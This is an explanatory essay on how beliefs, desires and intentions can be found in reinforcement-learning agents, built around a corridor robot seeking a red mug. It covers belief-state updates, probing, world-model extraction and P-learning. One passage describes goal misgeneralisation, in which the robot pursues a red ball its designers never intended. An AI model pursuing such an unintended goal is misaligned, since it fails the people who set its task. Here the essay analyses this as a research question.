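# Beliefs, desires and intentions in reinforcement-learning agents, and how well desires generalise

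## What are beliefs, desires and intentions, and what is a reinforcement-learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical score for the result, called a reward. Over many attempts, the learning procedure shifts the agent towards actions that bring higher rewards. Developers have used this method to train programs that play board games and control robots, and they now use it to train language models.

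Researchers often describe reinforcement-learning agents in the words people use for one another. They might say that an agent believes the exit is on the left, wants the coin and intends to go round the wall. Philosophers have long argued over what such words mean. Computer scientists borrowed three of them for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs with an explicit store for each. A reinforcement-learning agent usually has no part labelled "desire", so anyone who says it wants something needs to explain what in the agent constitutes that desire.

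A robot starts in the middle of a corridor with a room at each end, one of which contains a red mug. Reaching the mug earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, while every other step earns 0. At the start, the robot gets a glimpse through the left-hand doorway, and after that its camera shows only corridor until it enters a room. Once trained, it drives to the left-hand room and stops at the mug. We would naturally say that the robot believed the mug was in the left-hand room, wanted the mug (or perhaps just wanted red things), and kept going because it intended to go left.

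### Belief, desire and direction of fit

A belief and a desire can be about the same thing, but they differ in what should change when mind and world disagree. If the robot believes the mug is on the left when it is on the right, the belief is wrong and should change. If the robot wants to be at the mug but is still in the corridor, nothing is wrong with the desire, and the robot should drive to the mug. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit, which is mind-to-world for beliefs and world-to-mind for desires, as PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* puts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) traces the idea to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe and compares beliefs to declarative sentences and desires to commands.

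A belief is a state that represents how the world is and that changes when observations contradict it. A desire is a state that represents what the agent is disposed to bring about.

The metaphor of fit is intuitive but hard to make precise. On one reading, beliefs ought to conform to the world, and the world ought to conform to desires. On another, causal reading, the world tends to produce true beliefs, and desires tend to produce a world that satisfies them. The encyclopedia's entry reports no consensus on which reading is right. The causal reading is easier to apply to a robot, since an experimenter can move the mug and observe which internal states change in response.

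Some philosophers deny that desires have a world-to-mind direction of fit. Lauria and Deonna list the claim that they do among the "dogmas" of the literature on desire. *Pleasure and Desire* goes further and argues that desires represent how good or bad the options are for the creature, so they can be correct or incorrect just as beliefs can. On that view, world-to-mind fit belongs to the intentions that result from a decision and to the raw motor urge that accompanies a desire. This complicates the search for desires in reinforcement-learning agents, because such agents often contain a learned estimate of how good each situation is. The estimate steers action as a desire would, but training also corrects it against experience as if it were a belief.

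Defining desire by what an agent is disposed to bring about follows the action-based theory, the most widely held theory of desire. On a refined version of this theory, an agent desires something if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring that thing about. The condition about belief separates desires from other dispositions. For example, one robot might go left because it desires a mug and believes the mug is in the left-hand room, while another veers left because one of its wheels drags. The second robot is disposed to go left but doesn't desire to, just as someone who stutters doesn't desire to stutter. If both robots came to believe that the mug had moved to the right-hand room, the first would turn round and the second would keep veering left.

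The refined theory also has counterexamples. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault, and who through nerves becomes disposed to serve that way without wanting to fault. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to seeing something as good, to where attention goes, or to what drives learning.

It can also be unclear exactly what an agent desires. If Nora wants tea, we may not know whether having a cup would satisfy her or she must drink it, how soon she wants it, or whether stale tea would do. The robot's desire is harder to determine because nobody can ask it. In every training run it reached the same object, a red mug that stood where the reward arrived, so its behaviour in training fits a desire for mugs, for red things or for that particular object equally well.

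### Why intention is more than a strong desire

Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* describes a desire-belief model that reduces an intention to act to certain desires and beliefs of the agent. Donald Davidson held an early version, in which someone acts with an intention when their favourable attitude towards a kind of action, and their belief that this action is of that kind, explain what they do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) recounts, this account has trouble with intentions for the future. A person can intend to write a book review without having opened the book, so there is no action yet for the desire and the belief to explain.

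Michael Bratman's alternative treats intentions as parts of plans. An intention involves a commitment to act, which even the strongest desire need not. The agent tends to keep an intention without reconsidering it, and uses it as a starting point for working out means. For example, if the glimpse through the doorway told the robot nothing, left and right are equally attractive, but the robot can still settle on left and go. Intentions also have to be consistent with one another. An agent may want to be in both rooms at once, but it cannot sensibly plan to be. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) includes this in its definitions, requiring consistency among the intentions an agent has adopted but not among its desires.

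In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue that agents benefit from committing to plans because thinking takes time and the world changes meanwhile. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting no longer has to consider every way to spend the afternoon. They only have to work out how to get there, and they can rule out anything that would prevent them from attending and make other plans on the assumption that they will be in the room. Plans can also be partial. Someone may decide to buy a book before deciding which route to take or which credit card to use. Plans should be stable, since an agent that reconsiders them at every surprise saves no thinking, but they should also be revocable, so that the agent can respond to evidence that it is wrong.

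A straight path down the corridor is therefore poor evidence of an intention, because a robot that makes a fresh decision at every step, and chooses "left" each time, takes the same path as a robot that has committed to going left. If a little evidence for the right-hand room turns up halfway, enough to tip a fresh decision but not enough to be worth turning back for, only the committed robot will carry on.

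Philosophers still dispute how strictly a person's intentions must be consistent. People sometimes sensibly attempt two things they know they cannot both achieve, hoping to achieve one. Bratman replies that such a person intends only to try each, and Hugh McCann objects that this creates too many intention-like states. Others hold that there is no separate demand for consistency, only the ordinary reasons for acting one way or another. Whichever view is right, the idea that carries over to machines is that an intention is a desire or plan that the agent has committed to and that guides its next actions.

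### The parts of a reinforcement-learning agent

Murphy (2024) describes the basic loop in *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent keeps an internal state $z_t$, and its *policy* $\pi$ turns that state into an action, $a_t = \pi(z_t)$. The environment returns an *observation* $o_{t+1}$. The agent then updates its internal state using the old state, the action and the observation, and the loop repeats.

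The *state of the environment* is everything about the present that affects what happens next. In this example, it is the robot's location and which room holds the mug. If the observation reveals the full state, the problem is called a Markov decision process (MDP), and the agent doesn't need memory. The corridor problem is partially observed because the camera image halfway along is the same whichever room holds the mug. A robot that doesn't remember the earlier glimpse can only guess where the mug is.

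A policy may be a lookup table, a neural network or a long search through possible futures, and it may give probabilities for actions instead of a single choice. The policy alone determines how the agent behaves, so any other component affects behaviour only by feeding into the policy or helping to train it.

Training aims at the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

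Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. Say the mug is three steps away and $\gamma = 0.9$. The reward of 1 arrives on the third step, so the return is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. With $\gamma = 1$, every route that eventually reached the mug would have a return of 1, and training would give the robot no reason to hurry. (Designers who want speed without discounting can charge a small penalty for every step.)

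The *value function* gives the return to expect from a state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from there on:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

A close relative, $q_\pi(s,a)$, gives the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following the policy afterwards. Values at neighbouring states constrain each other, because the return from now equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step. Averaging over the possible actions $a$, next states $s'$ and rewards $r$ gives the Bellman equation:

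$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\left[\,r + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\,\right]$$

where $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the environment responds to action $a$ in state $s$ with next state $s'$ and reward $r$.

Suppose the glimpse leaves an 80 per cent chance that the mug is on the left, and each room is three steps from the middle of the corridor. If the robot goes left and finds the room empty, it needs six more steps to reach the mug, nine in all, for a return of $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. Going left is therefore worth about $0.8 \times 0.81 + 0.2 \times 0.43 \approx 0.73$, and going right about 0.51. The 80 per cent is the robot's belief. The reward of 1 at the end defines success, so it is closer to a desire. The 0.73 depends on both. If it changed, the cause could be new information about the mug or a change in what the mug is worth, and we couldn't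 tell which from that figure alone.

Reward and value are easy to confuse. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, uses coffee to explain the difference. Drinking the coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans is almost certainly not, but it has high expected value because it leads to drinking the coffee. Likewise, the first step to the left in the corridor earns no reward but still has value.

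Agents have to learn values from experience, and a common way is to correct each prediction by the one that follows it. Haas takes an example from weather forecasting. On Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90 per cent, and on Tuesday at 60. There is no need to wait for Saturday: Monday's figure can come down at once. *Temporal-difference learning* applies the same idea to value, with a step size $\alpha$ that sets how far each correction goes:

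$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\left[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,\right]$$

Textbooks differ on whether reward belongs to the environment or the agent. The usual diagram places it in the environment, because reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Murphy's diagram has the agent calculate reward by comparing its own state with a goal it holds. For animals, the first view is hard to defend, since nothing in nature provides a reward signal. Haas cites the psychologists Juechems and Summerfield, who call this the paradox of reward: the taste of an apple is just another sensory observation, and the animal has to assign it a value. Which of these quantities, if any, should be called a desire is a separate dispute.

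Some agents also learn a *world model*, a representation of how the world changes in response to actions. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls a method *model-based* only if it explicitly learns such a model and uses it to solve the problem; *model-free* methods learn from sampled experience without one. A model-free robot has learned that turning left after a red flash tends to bring reward, whereas a model-based robot has learned where turning left leads and can simulate both directions before it moves. If someone locks the left-hand door, the model-based robot may need only one observation to work out a new route, but the model-free robot may have to bump into the door many times before it lowers its estimate of the reward for turning left.

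The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) that reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He thinks those that use a model to search ahead can also do something we might reasonably call acting for reasons.

Many systems learn a policy, called the *actor*, and a value function, called the *critic*, at the same time. The learned value "guides the policy improvement" (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020, *Reinforcement Learning*). For example, the robot's actor might turn left from a spot that the critic values at 0.60. The critic values the new spot at 0.80, or 0.72 after discounting for the one-step delay. Because the step went better than the critic predicted, the learning rule makes the actor a little more likely to turn left there in future and raises the critic's estimate for the first spot. Once training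 ends, the developers can delete the critic without changing how the robot drives. This counts against locating such a robot's desires in the critic, at least after training.

A table could hold a value for every state in a world as small as the corridor. In larger worlds, a neural network replaces the table. It outputs a number or an action for any input, including inputs that are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike anything in training. The problem of generalisation is whether those outputs are good.

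### Where the three states could sit

Each of the three words now has several candidate homes, and each suggests a rough test.

| State | In the red-mug robot | Candidate homes in the agent | A rough test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | The mug is in the left room | Memory of past observations; a probability for each room; a world model | Show the robot the mug on the right: the state should change |
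| Desire | To reach the mug, or red things | The reward calculation; the value function; a goal given as an input; the policy's overall tendencies | Move the mug where the robot can see it: the robot should follow |
| Intention | Go left and keep going | A stored plan or subgoal; internal activity that persists and steers several steps | Give weak evidence for the right: the robot should hold its course |

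How an agent acquired a state matters as much as where the state is located in the agent, and sometimes a designer builds the state in. *Who and Where Am I?* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid with separate modules for value, belief, desire and intention. "Value" here means the character's lasting motivations, not expected return. The humanoid's belief is a map of the objects in the scene, which the program updates by merging newly perceived objects with those already on it. A language model generates temporary desires from that map and the character's profile, and the system then turns them into concrete plans. The desire module in such a system is already labelled, so nobody has to search for it, but the label does not guarantee that the module functions as a desire.

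Training can also produce a state that nobody designed. If remembering where it glimpsed the mug helped the robot earn reward, some pattern of activity in its network probably carries the information that the mug is on the left. Researchers have to find the pattern and then show that the robot uses it.

Alternatively, an observer may merely ascribe the state to the agent. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines evidence of intentional behaviour for an agent modelled as a fixed rule from states to actions, with no memory. Because such an agent cannot store a commitment from one step to the next, an observer has to infer any intention from how its choices relate to events of interest, such as reaching a goal or having a collision. Philosophers of desire divide along a similar line. Functionalists take a desire to be an internal state that plays the right causal role, whereas interpretationists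 take it to be a state of the whole creature, which exists because the creature's behaviour makes sense in light of it. An interpretationist can credit the robot with a desire for the mug from its behaviour alone, but a functionalist will want to examine its internal states.

### Three meanings of "desire generalises poorly"

The claim that desires generalise poorly runs together three different failures, and evidence for one says little about the others.

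One kind of failure is pursuing the wrong goal. If the robot can see a red ball in the left-hand room and a blue mug in the right-hand one, and it drives smoothly to the ball, its steering and eyesight are fine, but it is pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The goal is wrong only relative to the designers' intention. In training, every red thing was a mug and every mug was red, so going to the ball didn't contradict anything the robot had learned.

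An agent can also misjudge value while its goal stays the same. If the same robot is moved to a building with longer corridors and the red mug is unchanged, its value function may give a low estimate for a spot two steps from the mug. If the robot chooses its actions using those estimates, it will wander or turn back. A similar error can occur when someone gives the agent a new goal and it has to estimate how promising each situation is for that goal. Comparing the estimate with the return the agent actually collects from that situation reveals the error. This comparison does not always reveal goal misgeneralisation, because the value function may correctly give a low estimate for the ball, which earns nothing, while a separate policy still drives the robot to it. If the value function has also learned to respond to red, it will rate the ball highly, and the robot will have both faults.

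The remaining failure is an onlooker's mistake about another agent's desire. Suppose a second robot watches the first collect red mugs, then has to predict what it will do when a red ball and a blue mug appear. If the second robot expects it to choose the mug and it goes for the ball, the second robot was wrong about what the first wanted. The first robot may have wanted red things all along, and its desire may have carried over perfectly to the new room.

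## How does an agent represent what it believes?

The corridor robot had an 80 per cent belief that the mug was on the left. An agent that cannot see the whole situation has to calculate such a figure from what it has observed and done. Engineers have known the correct calculation for decades, and it does not involve reward, which makes belief easier to define than desire or intention. Finding a belief in a trained network is harder, because nobody programs the calculation into the network.

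### The belief-state update

The corridor problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation $o$ instead of the state $s$. When the agent takes action $a$, the environment moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and the new state produces observation $o$ with probability $p(o \mid s')$. The agent's *belief state*, $b_t(s)$, is the probability of each state given all observations and actions so far.

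Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, splits the update into two steps. In the prediction step, the agent works out where its last action has probably taken things, before looking at the new observation:

$$\bar b_t(s') = \sum_s p(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)$$

The correction step then weights each state by how well it explains the new observation:

$$b_t(s') = \frac{p(o_t \mid s')\, \bar b_t(s')}{\sum_{s''} p(o_t \mid s'')\, \bar b_t(s'')}$$

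The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the robot starts with no idea where the mug is, so the left-hand room has a probability of 0.5. It has a sensor that reports "left" or "right" and is correct 80 per cent of the time. The mug stays where it is, so the prediction step leaves the 0.5 alone. If the sensor reports "left", the correction step gives

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

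A second "left" reading raises the probability from 0.8 to $0.64 / 0.68 \approx 0.94$, assuming the sensor's errors are independent. A second reading of "right" would have returned it to 0.5, and a state counts as a belief because evidence can correct it in this way.

The prediction step matters once the mug can move. If there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody moves it to the other room between the two readings, the robot's probability for the left room drops from 0.8 to $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$ before the second reading, and a second "left" raises it to only 0.92. The older reading counts for less because it may be out of date.

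Once the robot has the belief state, it can discard the individual readings, because the belief state keeps everything in the history that matters for acting well. This idealised agent's beliefs and desires are separate by construction, so doubling the mug's value would change the value of every route to it but not the 0.94.

An exact belief update requires the correct probabilities for how the world changes and how the sensor errs, and it has to sum over every possible state. A robot with a camera in a real building can't do this, so engineers use approximations, such as tracking a few thousand guesses about the state rather than every possibility. In reinforcement learning, a network usually learns its own summary of the past instead.

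### How recurrent networks come to track beliefs

A *recurrent network* has a memory, called its hidden state, which is a list of numbers it carries from each step to the next. It computes the new hidden state from the old one, the last action and the latest observation. The belief update takes the same inputs in the same order, so a recurrent network could in principle carry it out.

The odds on the left-hand room start at 1 to 1, and each "left" reading multiplies them by 4, so two readings raise them to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so in this simplest case a network can track the belief exactly just by adding up evidence. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that if there is no randomness in how one state leads to the next,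 a linear recurrent filter exactly reproduces the logits of the belief. Logits are the raw scores that a standard function converts into probabilities. Once the mug can move at random, the prediction step mixes the probabilities of the two rooms, and simple addition is no longer exact. For worlds with only a little randomness, the paper constructs a second linear filter that identifies the state with almost no error.

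A network that could hold a belief won't necessarily learn to do so in training. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested whether networks do in a maze much like the red-mug corridor. The agent walks along a corridor to a junction, where a treasure lies either up or down, and only the agent's first observation shows which. Reaching the treasure gives a reward of 4, and bumping into a wall gives a reward of −0.1. They trained networks with five types of recurrent unit to estimate the value of each action, without ever giving them a belief state. At intervals during training, they estimated how many bits of information the hidden state carried about the correct belief.

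The hidden states' information about the belief rose during training. A corridor of length 50 has 102 combinations of position and maze layout, so a hidden state could carry at most $\log_2 102 \approx 6.7$ bits. The best networks reached about 6.5, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return. Across networks and stages of training, return and belief information correlated at 0.82, or 0.53 in a corridor twice as long. Both quantities grow with training, so we can't conclude from the correlation alone that better beliefs caused better performance. The 5-bit minimum is stronger evidence, because an agent that has lost track of the layout can only guess at the junction.

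Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, gave their networks even less reason to form beliefs. The networks had 50 units, took no actions and only had to predict future reward, a single number. The researchers simulated an experiment with mice in which an odour signals that a drink will arrive between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. In one version, the drink fails to arrive in 10 per cent of trials, so the longer the wait after an odour, the more confident an ideal observer becomes that no drink is coming.

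The correct belief in this experiment is a list of 25 probabilities. The researchers fitted a linear formula to reconstruct those probabilities from the network's activity, then tested it on new trials. When drinks were sometimes missing, the formula accounted for 67 per cent of the variance in the beliefs, up from 41 per cent before training. When the drink always came, it accounted for 61 per cent, up from 38 per cent. Learning to predict one number therefore led the networks to encode much of the correct belief.

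Networks with only two units also learned to predict reward accurately, even though their activity resembled the full belief much less. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in agents that act. When trained on reward alone, these agents can behave almost perfectly without learning the compact belief state. For example, the readings "left, right" and "right, left" both bring the robot back to 0.5, so an ideal belief state treats them as the same. A network may represent them differently and still drive to the correct room.

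To detect this, Kuo and colleagues used a stricter test than reading the belief out of the network. They trained one mapping from the network's states to the ideal belief states and another in the opposite direction, then checked whether the mapped states matched and produced equally good behaviour. A network counts as equivalent only if it passes in both directions. They compared ordinary agents with predictive agents, whose memory learned by predicting the next observation and reward. In the predictive agents, the reward signal trained only the policy that read from that memory. These agents came closer to the ideal beliefs across a wide range of tasks, even where both kinds of agent acted optimally.

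The difference also appeared in the agents' behaviour when they had to seek information. One task has ten levers, one of which gives a reward of 5 while the others give 1. An eleventh lever gives 1 or less, but its reward identifies the best lever (0.3 means lever three), so an agent has to accept a low reward now to learn which lever gives 5. In tasks of this kind, only the predictive agents learned both the right beliefs and the right policy.

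### What a probe cannot show

The linear formula in the mouse experiment is a *probe*, a simple classifier or regression trained to read information out of a network's activity. To probe the corridor robot, researchers would record its network's activity on many runs, label each moment with the probability that the mug was on the left, and fit a formula that predicts this probability from the activity. If the formula worked on new runs, the activity would contain information about the probability.

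Information about beliefs may be present in a network for uninteresting reasons. The 41 per cent that Hennig and colleagues could read out before training came from networks with random weights. The activity of a large random network mixes traces of its recent inputs, and a probe can learn to reconstruct almost anything from them. With suitable random weights, the researchers could read out beliefs and predict reward nearly as well from networks whose memory had never been trained as from trained ones. A probe's score therefore means little without an untrained network for comparison.

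The two groups did differ in how their activity changed over time. An ideal observer has to wait up to 14 time steps after an odour, the longest possible delay, but only 10 after a drink before the next odour becomes possible. All the trained 50-unit networks took longer to settle after an odour than after a drink, and the untrained ones did not show this pattern.

A trained network can hold information that is of no use to the agent. Lambrechts and colleagues added variables to their mazes that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. The hidden state's information about these variables fell during training, but with four of them in the corridor maze, it still carried more bits about the irrelevant variables than about the relevant ones. A researcher who probed only for the drifting variables would have found them and might have wrongly concluded that the agent's choices depended on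 them.

To find out whether the robot uses the information, researchers have to change it. They could replace the activity that stands for "mug on the left" with the activity that stands for "mug on the right", leave everything else alone, and watch which way the robot turns. If it still goes left, the probe was reading information that doesn't affect the robot's steering. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the belief is absent, because the network may store the belief in a form the probe is too simple to read, or may keep only the part its task requires.

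Designers who build a belief into an agent face the same problem, because the policy may not use it. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) added a layer to the policy to represent particular beliefs, such as whether a door is locked, and trained it on the true answers. (Their agents also predict one another's beliefs.) A second channel beside the layer carries whatever else the policy needs. The policy could get all its information from that channel without using the belief layer, so the researchers penalised any overlap between the information in the two. As a result, information about the door reaches the rest of the policy mainly through the belief layer.

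### What competent behaviour requires

Another approach uses an agent's performance to work out what it must represent, without examining its network. Halfway along the corridor, the robot can rely only on its memory. Suppose the earlier evidence favours left on some runs and right on others, and the mug is on the favoured side 80 per cent of the time. A robot that remembers the evidence can be right 80 per cent of the time. If its memory is the same whichever side the evidence favoured, it has to choose the same way in both cases. Over equal numbers of left and right runs, it will then be right 50 per cent of the time, which is 37.5 per cent below the best possible success rate.

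*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) formalises this as a theorem about any agent that bets on future observations. If two histories call for opposite and confident bets, an agent that stores them identically must lose by a calculable amount, so an agent whose average loss is smaller must store them differently. The theorem covers agents that sometimes choose at random, and it allows occasional failures because it concerns average performance.

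These bets reveal less than a full belief state. The robot bets on the left-hand room whether its probability is 0.8 or 0.94, so we can't infer the probability from the bet. Nayebi solves this by offering the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery with known odds. If the lottery wins 90 per cent of the time, a robot at 0.8 should take the lottery and a robot at 0.94 should bet on the room. We can find the robot's probability by varying the lottery's odds. The theorem also doesn't cover distinctions that no task tests. For example, an agent whose rewards never depend on the colour of the carpet has no need to remember it.

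Besides beliefs about its present situation, an agent may have beliefs about how the world works, such as where a left turn leads or how often a door sticks. It could store these in an explicit world model, but model-free agents lack one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent has this information even without an explicit model.

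The agent is *goal-conditioned*, meaning that it receives a description of its current goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and the number of subgoals is its depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, so that the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. The world must have a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and its rules must not change. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

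The extraction works by giving the agent choices between two bets. Suppose the door to the left-hand room sticks, and a push opens it 70 per cent of the time. The robot must flash its left or right light, then push the door ten times. If it flashes left, it succeeds when the door opens at most $k$ times. If it flashes right, it succeeds when the door opens more than $k$ times. A competent robot chooses the more likely outcome. With $k$ at 6 it should flash right, because the probability of seven or more openings is 0.65. With $k$ at 7 it should flash left. From the point where it switches, we can infer that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time, even if we have never seen the door. Repeating this for every state, action and possible next state yields a complete model of the world from the agent's choices alone.

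Richens and colleagues bound the error of each recovered probability $\hat P$ against the true probability $P$:

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the sticking door and an agent with a 10 per cent failure rate, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of depth 100, and 0.02 at depth 1,000. Greater depth can make up for unreliability, since the error is still within 0.03 for an agent that fails half the time at depth 1,000. The guarantee is poor for rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the bound for the agent with a 10 per cent failure rate at depth 100 would be about 0.005. That is five times the probability of the door opening, so the agent could treat the door as permanently shut and still be within the bound.

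A real agent is likely to fail completely at some goals, which breaks the competence assumption. The researchers therefore tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Although every agent had some goals it always failed, the recovered models were still accurate on average. They became more accurate as the agents could handle deeper goals, at roughly the rate the theorem predicts.

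None of this applies to an agent whose goals must all be met immediately after its first action. Even an optimal policy for such goals contains no useful information about the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues also left open what happens when the agent can't see the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to that case and to agents that act at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve one without realising it. After the first choice, the best policy for these goals is to move at random until they are met, which works only because the agent can take as long as it needs. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if there were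 a penalty for taking time.

The recovered model meets part of the definition of belief, because it represents how the world is. But the theorem concerns a fixed policy, and doesn't require that policy to respond if the rules of the world change. If someone repaired the door, a robot that had finished learning might go on choosing as if it still stuck, whereas a belief would change. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information. As Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent uses a model when it acts, and probes have the same limitation.

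The method has an advantage over probing because it needs only the agent's choices, not access to its internal activity. It also avoids the worry that the probe computed the belief itself instead of reading it from the agent. Richens and colleagues are also wary of the editing test. They argue that expecting an agent to behave sensibly after someone edits its picture of the world already assumes that it has a causal model, so the test risks circularity. This is a fair objection to using edits as proof of a world model, but it has less force when edits are used only to test whether a particular pattern of activity affects which way the robot turns.

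### Recovering a world model from values

A single value, such as the robot's 0.73 for going left, can't be separated into what the robot believes and what the mug is worth. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) show in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that this separation is often possible given values for several goals.

Their starting point is the Bellman equation for an agent with goals, where $Q(s,a,g)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$, and $V$ is the value of the state that follows:

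$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\left[\,r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)\,\right]$$

Ordinary value learning treats the world as fixed and adjusts $Q$ until the two sides of the Bellman equation agree. *P-learning*, which Letcher and colleagues introduce, keeps the agent's $Q$ fixed and adjusts $p$ to find a model of the world in which the agent's values would make sense.

The robot's values for one goal may not be enough to work out which way its "drive" button takes it. Suppose the robot is in the middle of the corridor and its goal is to come back there. Pressing the button is worth 0.9 whichever way the robot goes, since it will need one more step to return. For a second goal, reaching the left-hand room three steps away, pressing the button is worth 0.81 if it drives the robot left and about 0.66 if it drives it right, so we can infer the direction from this value.

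In a finite world without chance, a single goal is enough for almost any choice of rewards, although simple goals like returning to the middle can be exceptions. In a world with chance, every possible next state has an unknown probability and each goal contributes only one equation, so the general guarantee needs at least as many goals as states. Continuous worlds mostly require goals that cover a whole region.

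In practice, far fewer goals can be enough to recover a model. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to control Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, and gave it four goals, each a fingertip position one unit from the centre in a different direction. The agent's value estimates were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the model the researchers recovered from them had an error of only 0.00012.

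Bad value estimates can still contain good information about the world, so an agent can misjudge how promising a situation is without misunderstanding how the world works. The estimates may be informative because P-learning depends on how the values of neighbouring states fit together, and values can fit together well even when they are wrong overall.

The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model, for three goals the agent had never had: a fingertip position twice as far out, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular speed of rotation. Back in the real simulator, all three policies were close to optimal, although the original training had rewarded only position. However, the arm and its physics were the same throughout, and a learned model can still fail on new combinations of familiar things. The researchers also used the model themselves, so the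 experiment doesn't show that the original agent could have used it to pursue a speed.

P-learning applies in fewer cases than the dilemmas do. It works only on agents that learn action values, it requires the reward for each goal, and Letcher and colleagues haven't extended it to worlds that the agent can only partly observe. But it allows a direct comparison between agents that want different things. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, the researchers trained one agent to reach four positions and another to reach four velocities. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true physics, so the agents' action values implied almost the same world even though their goals differed. Some of the error the models share may come from the extraction procedure, which was the same for both.

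## Which part of an agent counts as its desire?

The two Mountain Car agents had almost the same picture of the world and still pursued different goals, so the difference in what they wanted must have been in another part of the agents. In the corridor robot, the desire could be in the calculation that produces reward, the learned estimates of value, a learned prediction of reward that the robot uses for planning, or the general tendencies of its policy, and each of these has defenders. To count as the desire, a candidate has to guide the robot before it reaches the mug. It also has to combine with the robot's beliefs, so that the robot goes to the other room when it learns the mug has moved there.

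### The reward calculation

Haas quotes the "reward hypothesis" from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, according to which everything we mean by an agent's goals amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. If that is right, we can identify the robot's desires directly from its reward calculation. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold a related view about people, the reward theory of desire. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) explains that, on this theory, to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. Their example is Juan, a novice dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If Juan's brain responds with a signal that reinforces the step, then he wanted the smile, or something it stood for, such as her approval.

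Warren Quinn described a case that is a problem for the action-based theory. He imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The man is disposed to turn on radios, but it seems wrong to say he wants them on. Under Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, he may not want them on, because a disposition to act need not involve any reward.

The reward theory gives odd results for a trained robot, though. *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* (Butlin, 2026) considers a feedforward network, which passes each input straight through to an output. In ordinary model-free training, the learning procedure adjusts the weights after the network has acted, so the reward makes no difference to how the network processed that input. (Some systems take their past rewards as inputs, and those rewards can affect what they do next.)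 Once training ends, nothing the robot encounters triggers any learning. The reward theory then implies that the robot wants nothing, even though it still drives to the mug.

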